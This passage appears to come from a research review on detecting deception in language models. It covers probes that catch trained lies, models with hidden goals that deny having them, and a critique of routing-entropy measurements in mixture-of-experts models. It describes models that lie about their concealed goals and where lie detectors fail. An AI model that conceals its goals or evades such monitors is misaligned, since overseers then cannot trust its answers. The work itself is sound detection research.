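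A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

The first probe still ranked the trained lies above honest answers more often than not, with an AUC of 0.75, but its cutoff, set on ordinary text, no longer worked. Nyoma's score has the same limitation, because it only shows which of two answers scores higher and provides no cutoff for judging one alone. Cutoffs are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues corrected a coding error in an earlier study and found that its probe detected 73 percent of lies, not 96 percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

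Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more training data and with probes that read several layers and tokens. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations, half with a false statement and half without, and they controlled for length and number of messages. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" These conversations include all four combinations of a true or false first answer and a true or false reply to the question, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first answer was false or that the reply is "yes".

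They then tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. A model that denies having its hidden goal is lying, but a model without that goal can truthfully give the same denial, so the text alone does not reveal the lie. For each model, they tested how well a probe separated denials of its own goal from denials of goals it did not have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

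These results are for a kind of lie that was not in the probes' training data. But the researchers kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed and honest denials whose reasoning showed no sign of lying, which may have made the task easier. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe added little on this test. Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations when the model's goal comes up, whether or not it is lying.

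### Routing entropy and token position

Length and position can distort routing measurements too. Shorthill, an independent developer, described an example in a 2026 post on LessWrong. The forum's moderators marked the post as below their standard for writing about AI. It is weak evidence for its main claim, but it clearly documents an error in Shorthill's earlier work.

Shorthill calculated the entropy of the router's probabilities at each token and averaged it over the prompt. Across 168 prompts in DeepSeek R1, this average had a correlation of 0.84 with prompt complexity (p = 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵). Two other models gave similar results. But complex prompts were also longer, and the average correlated more strongly with prompt length, at 0.88. Using only the last token reduced the correlation with complexity to 0.02.

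The router's probabilities are exact, so this is not a counting error. Shorthill's explanation is that entropy rises with a token's position, so longer prompts have a higher average. But if entropy kept rising throughout the prompt, the last token would also have higher entropy in longer prompts. The results fit better if entropy rises early and then levels off. Short prompts would then have a lower average because the early tokens make up a larger share of them, while the last token would be little affected.

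A second experiment avoided the length problem by giving both prompts in each pair the same number of tokens. Shorthill wrote 30 pairs that differ in one word, "this system" or "a system". The word appears in a paragraph between two copies of a fixed text. Each of five models had a significant difference in at least one of two measures, and on this basis the post claims that text about the model itself changes the routing.

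When either of two measures can be reported, each model has two chances at a false positive. The table applies Holm's correction to all ten tests, counting the three blank results as non-significant.

| Model | Last token, p | All tokens, p | Lower p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 397B | 0.00009 | 0.000000006 | 0.00000006 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 0.001 | 0.006 |
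| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.011 | – | 0.055 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 0.021 | 0.084 |

Results for three models remain significant after correction. If the correction covered only the seven published p-values, all five would remain significant, so excluding the missing results changes the conclusion. The post describes the missing results as absent effects, which is a reason to count them.

The three remaining results are unlikely to be noise, but they may reflect the wording. Shorthill checked for this by comparing "this paradox" with "a paradox" and found no significant difference, but tested only DeepSeek V3.1, one of the two models that drop out. In GLM-5, "your system" differed from "a system" in the same direction as "this system" did. Self-reference could explain this, but so could the fact that "this" and "your" both point to a particular system, while "a" does not. Comparing "that system" with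 "a system" would help distinguish the two explanations.

A researcher could use the same layout to compare the routing of honest and deceptive answers. Each answer would sit between the same prompt and the same closing text, and the researcher would measure routing only at the closing tokens. Counting experts at one such token in 30 pairs would give OLMoE a noise floor of 7/120 = 0.058 nats. Comparing the router's exact probabilities would avoid the counting error, but the wording of the answers could still affect routing at later tokens. The study would therefore also need control pairs of honest answers that differ from each other as much as the honest and deceptive ones do.
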